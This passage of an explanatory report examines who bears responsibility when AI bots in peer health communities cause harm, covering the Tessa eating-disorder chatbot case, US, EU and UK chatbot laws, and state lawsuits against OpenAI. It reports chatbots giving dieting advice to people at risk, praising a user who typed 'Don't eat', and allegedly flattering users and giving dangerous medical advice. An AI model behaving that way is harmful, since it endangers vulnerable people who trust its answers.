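Members should help decide in advance what would end the trial, such as a single approved reply that tells someone to stop a prescribed medicine without asking their doctor. Some communities will reasonably refuse to take part, as several did when *PeerPen*'s researchers asked to recruit there. If volunteers in a participating community miss most of the planted errors, the team should stop using drafts, even if everyone likes them.

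## Who is responsible when an automated agent does harm?

Suppose a charity hosts the colitis community on its own site and runs a bot that answers posts at night. The bot tells a member that, after a year without symptoms, she could reasonably take a break from her tablets. She stops taking them, and three weeks later she is in hospital with a flare. The table lists who might bear some responsibility in a case like this.

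| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves in general, but little about this community | The model's training, safeguards and terms of use | Claims that the product was unsafe or the marketing misleading |
| Platform | Every post on the site, and how its own features work | Where AI appears, and whether moderators can turn it off | Duties in Europe and Britain and, in the US, its own bot's words more than members' |
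| Host charity or company | The community's purpose, members' complaints and the bot's instructions | Which bot it uses, what the bot may discuss and whether it runs | Duties on operators, and its promises to members |
| Volunteer moderators | The members, the local norms and a thread's history | Rules, individual posts and whatever settings the platform offers | Usually little in law, though members may blame them first |
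| Member who pastes a reply | What they asked the chatbot, but perhaps not whether the answer is right | Whether to post it | Breaking the community's rules and, in principle, harm from what they post |

In this case the charity is both platform and host, so it has the most control. It could have told the bot not to discuss stopping treatment, or chosen not to install it. On a large platform, the people who get blamed are less likely to control the bot. Reddit's moderators, for example, couldn't turn off Reddit Answers, though its answers appeared under their communities' names. A member who pastes in bad advice is easy to identify and ban, but can't change the chatbot that wrote it.

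Many charities buy their bot from an intermediary rather than directly from the model's developer. The intermediary may be able to change the bot without the charity noticing.

### The Tessa case

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). It talked to people one at a time and wasn't part of a peer community, but the same dispute over responsibility could arise wherever a charity offers a company's software under its own name.

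Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that designed Tessa, a chatbot meant to teach a course on body image using prewritten replies. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began funding the work in 2018, and the company Cass ran the chatbot. In a small study described in WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, worries about weight and shape fell more among college students who used Tessa than in a comparison group. Another study by the team found that Tessa missed warning signs. When it asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

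NEDA also ran a helpline with a handful of paid staff and 90 to 165 volunteers at a time, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and more of them involved suicide or abuse. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days.

On March 31, 2023, four days after the helpline's staff notified NEDA that they had voted to unionize, NEDA told them it was eliminating their jobs. NEDA denied that the two were related. It emailed volunteers that it would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, meaning Tessa. In June it said the decisions to cut the jobs and to turn to Tessa had been separate, and that it hadn't meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

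In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa gave her a weight-loss target and told her to cut calories. Maxwell also said it recommended buying calipers to measure body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Such advice can feed an eating disorder, even if it may sound ordinary to most people.

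A NEDA vice president publicly called Maxwell's account "a flat out lie", then briefly apologized after seeing screenshots, according to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. NEDA took down the chatbot, Tessa, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it the screenshots. The parties then disagreed about who had known what.

| Disputed point | NEDA | Cass | Original designers |
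|---|---|---|---|
| A generative feature, added in 2022, that let Tessa write new answers | Cass never told it, and it would not have approved | The feature was part of a "systems upgrade" that NEDA's contract covered | They had designed a bot with only prewritten replies |
| A complaint in October 2022 that Tessa was sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy | It passed the complaint on | The text was prewritten, not generated | They didn't write it |
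| A generated answer in early 2023 that broke NEDA's guidelines | Its chief executive didn't know which event Cass meant | NEDA reported the answer, and Cass dealt with it right away | No public account |

NEDA at first gave a different explanation, telling Cheddar for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* that someone had "hacked" Tessa and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's account of a planned upgrade makes hacking unlikely. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, because Tessa's designers mentioned a "proprietary AI algorithm" in their own description of it.

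If Cass is right about early 2023, NEDA had seen a bad generated answer months before Maxwell did, whereas NEDA's account implies that a supplier changed how a health tool worked without telling the charity whose name was on it. Both organizations apologized. The public accounts can't settle which version is right, though the contract and a dated record of changes might. More than 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders can't tell how many of them received dieting advice.

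### Which laws apply to a community's bot?

No single law covers every bot in a peer health community. The table shows how the main US, EU and UK laws apply as of December 2026.

| Law | Does it apply to a moderator bot? | Does it apply to a responder bot? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots | No | Yes, if the bot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
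| California's Adam's Law, on children and companion chatbots | No | Yes, for the same kind of bot, mainly where children can use it |
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | Probably not | Possibly, in a mental health community |
| US Section 230, which gives immunity | Yes, it usually protects whoever runs the bot | Probably not, for text the bot writes itself |
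| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only if the bot talks to members | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Partly | Mainly if the service doesn't control the bot |

### California and Illinois

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. A bot that replies once in a public thread and doesn't remember members probably falls outside this definition, but the word "capable" leaves some doubt because the same model could sustain a relationship if its operator allowed it. A bot that remembers members and comforts them in private messages would almost certainly count. The definition doesn't mention whether a bot keeps a user's history, which makes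 it slightly broader than New York's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A summarizer might be excluded because the bill exempts bots used only for analysis of source information.

If the law applies, the operator must tell people that the bot isn't human whenever a reasonable person could be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027 it must report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law has no exemption for charities or small operators.

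Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, adds duties to protect children, most of which take effect in July 2027. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from flattering children excessively, claiming to be human or trying to diagnose or treat them, with an exception for regulated medical devices. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text is less strict, because when a threat is credible and imminent, the operator can instead connect the child directly to a crisis helpline.

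A shorter California law applies to both kinds of bot. Under section 1714.46, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The colitis charity, its supplier and the model's developer therefore couldn't use that defense. They could still argue that the reply didn't cause the flare, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The section doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them.

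Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, but defines it as help from "individuals with lived experience" of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. A bot has no such experience, so its operator probably can't use the exemption.

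Not every reply is illegal, because the law defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. That probably excludes an answer about steroids. A bot that coaches members of a depression forum every night is at much greater risk of breaking the law. A peer who edits and sends a model's draft may still be giving peer support, since a person with lived experience provides it, but the law doesn't address replies co-written with a model.

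The law also bars licensed professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. If a community's moderators were licensed clinicians and their work counted as therapy, this could restrict their use of a crisis detector, while untrained volunteers could use the same software freely.

### Does US platform immunity cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, is the main reason forums are rarely held liable for what their members write. It protects any "provider or user" of an online service, as quoted in Reason, from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Volunteer moderators are users, so it can protect them too. A separate provision protects people who remove objectionable material in good faith.

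Section 230 therefore covers a moderator bot fairly well, because if the bot leaves up a member's advice to stop taking steroids, the words are still the member's. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* describes a Massachusetts court's three-part test, the last part of which requires that another party provided the information. A platform will struggle to meet that requirement for a responder bot, since the platform's own model writes the reply.

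Two rulings from March 2026 illustrate the difference, though they concern investment scams on Facebook, not health. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images in fraudulent ads, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which the same judge decided on the same day, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had promoted the ads, and Meta won. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests one reading of *Bouck*: immunity may cover text that a model copies word for word but not new text that it writes. Under that reading, Reddit might be immune when Reddit Answers quotes a member's sentence about heroin, but not when the model writes its own.

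The judge in *Bouck* also rejected Meta's argument that no person had looked at the ads because software reviewed them, an excuse that moderators might be tempted to use. The judge said that Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't then claim ignorance. Goldman finds this reasoning superficial because it skips the hard question of when a company "knows" what its software has processed.

Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning in *Bouck* should extend. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that immunity should cover generative tools because their output depends on what users ask for and they work the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. This argument is stronger for an ad tool than for a bot that answers a seeker who didn't ask for its help. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that neither part of Section 230 should protect a company's generated text. Courts have recently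 become more reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI early in a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026).

However, a defendant that loses immunity can still win the case. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June because federal securities law barred their claims. Someone harmed by a health bot would have to prove that the defendant was negligent or committed some other wrong, and that the bot's reply caused the harm.

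### The EU and the UK

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A responder bot in a health community needs a clear label because replies in a thread normally come from people. The duty also covers a moderator bot that writes to members about their removed posts, but not one that only sorts posts. It doesn't extend to a member who pastes in a chatbot's answer for personal reasons.

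When a hosting service removes or restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the service to give the author a clear and specific reason and disclose whether it used automated means. Small hosts have this duty too. Article 20 also requires platforms to offer an internal appeal that software alone can't decide, but it exempts small companies. A volunteer forum with no income may fall outside the whole act, which covers services normally provided for payment. It is also unclear how Article 17 applies when a volunteer on a large platform enforces a community's own rule, because the duty falls on the company that hosts the post.

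The UK's Online Safety Act applies to forums of any size with enough of a link to the UK. They must assess the risk of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide, and act on it. Members have a right to complain if a service removes their post as illegal, or if its automated detection removes a post in a way its terms didn't describe. If a bot removes a member's story under a "no dosing advice" rule, the member won't always have that right.

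Under section 55 of the act, a responder bot can count as a user only if the service's provider doesn't control it. Posts by a bot that moderators install on someone else's platform may therefore be "user-generated content", which the platform must police, while posts by a forum's own bot are not. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, which would narrow this gap. Even then, bad advice to an adult about colitis tablets would rarely be illegal content.

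### What OpenAI is accused of

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states argue that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about these risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

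*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had filed the first state suit in June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes similar claims in that suit, including that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice.

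Two private suits are closer to what happens in a peer health community. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, told a man that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous" hours before a medical emergency. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* appears to describe the same case, in which the man alleges that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In the second suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering the medicine that was keeping her alive.

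These are all allegations, and no US court appears to have decided whether a company is liable for health advice that its model wrote. Even if the states' cases succeed, they may do little for communities. They concern ChatGPT and how OpenAI described it, while a community's bot usually uses a model through an API, with instructions written by someone other than OpenAI. The cases are still a warning to hosts, because a charity that advertises its bot as safe is making its own promise to the public.

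In a separate case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A community with a crisis detector would find the first argument harder to make, because the detector may have flagged the post. This could discourage a charity worried about liability from looking for members in danger, or from keeping records when it does.

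### What accountability needs in practice

In the colitis case, the first step is to switch the bot off, and a volunteer who sees the reply at midnight should be able to do this without waiting for the supplier. The community also needs a plan for running without the bot. Posts that a moderator bot was holding should go to a person, or they may stay hidden. If the crisis detector is off, members need to know that there may be nobody watching overnight.

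The charity then has to find out what happened. A useful log records the seeker's post, the thread as it stood, the bot's instructions, the model's version, any text it retrieved, its reply and whether a person approved it. Rules Hub already logs why it acted, but a responder bot needs logs too. The charity could use them to find and write to everyone else the bot had told to take a break from treatment. Without logs, it would be in NEDA's position. Because the logs also contain members' health details, the charity should limit who can read them and delete them on a set date unless there has been an incident. Adam's Law will require operators to keep some records of conversations about children's self-harm for at least three years.

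A named person with authority over both the bot and the supplier's contract should be responsible when the bot does harm, not whichever volunteer is on duty. The Tessa dispute suggests that the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or adding a feature. The responsible person can then rerun a set of difficult old posts and compare the new replies with the earlier ones before members see any from the changed bot.

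When a post is removed, its author needs to know which rule it broke, whether software made the decision, and how to reach a person who can reverse it. Appeals need to be quick because restoring a post after three days doesn't recover the replies it would have received. The moderator should move a restored post back to the top of the forum.

Incident reports should cover near misses as well as injuries. After the 2022 complaint about Tessa, someone quickly removed the text about snacks, but months later the parties still disagreed about who had written it. A proper report would have covered how the text got there and what else had come from the same source. The colitis charity should send its report to the supplier and the model's developer, since other communities may use the same model, and publish a short version without the member's details. Adam's Law will require some operators to accept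 reports from outsiders, and by 2028 California's attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots.

### Could heavy duties close small communities?

A volunteer who personally funds a forum can't hire a lawyer to decide whether its bot is a companion chatbot. Under Senate Bill 243, if 50 injured members each proved one violation, the volunteer would owe at least $50,000 plus legal fees. That risk might lead a sensible volunteer to close the forum long before anyone sued.

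NEDA's helpline gives this argument some support. When NEDA told volunteers it was ending the service, it cited legal liability, duties to report self-harm and child abuse, and rising insurance premiums. The rules may therefore have helped push a charity from human support toward a chatbot that turned out to be unsafe. But this is NEDA's own explanation, and the timing gave staff reason to suspect that their union was the real cause.

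Lawmakers have heard similar objections from businesses. The California Assembly's *AB 2023*, an analysis of the companion bill to Adam's Law, records one group's complaint that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. A children's advocacy institute complained that the bill was too weak. Adam's Law exempts operators with revenue under $500 million from its audits until 2032, but not from its risk assessments or crisis protocols. Small communities with a companion bot may find it easier to exclude everyone under 18, which would deprive newly diagnosed teenagers of the chance to meet others with the same disease.

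Most of the American duties apply only to communities that run a bot, so a volunteer can avoid them by not installing one. The European and British duties are harder to avoid because they can apply to a forum run entirely by people. If those duties drive independent forums onto large platforms, members will have less control over AI than before.

It would be fairer for the companies that build and sell the bots to do the expensive work, since they can test a crisis protocol or build a logging system once for thousands of communities. The host would still need to label the bot, name its owner and make sure that someone can switch it off. These steps cost very little, and a community that can't manage them shouldn't run a bot that answers sick people.
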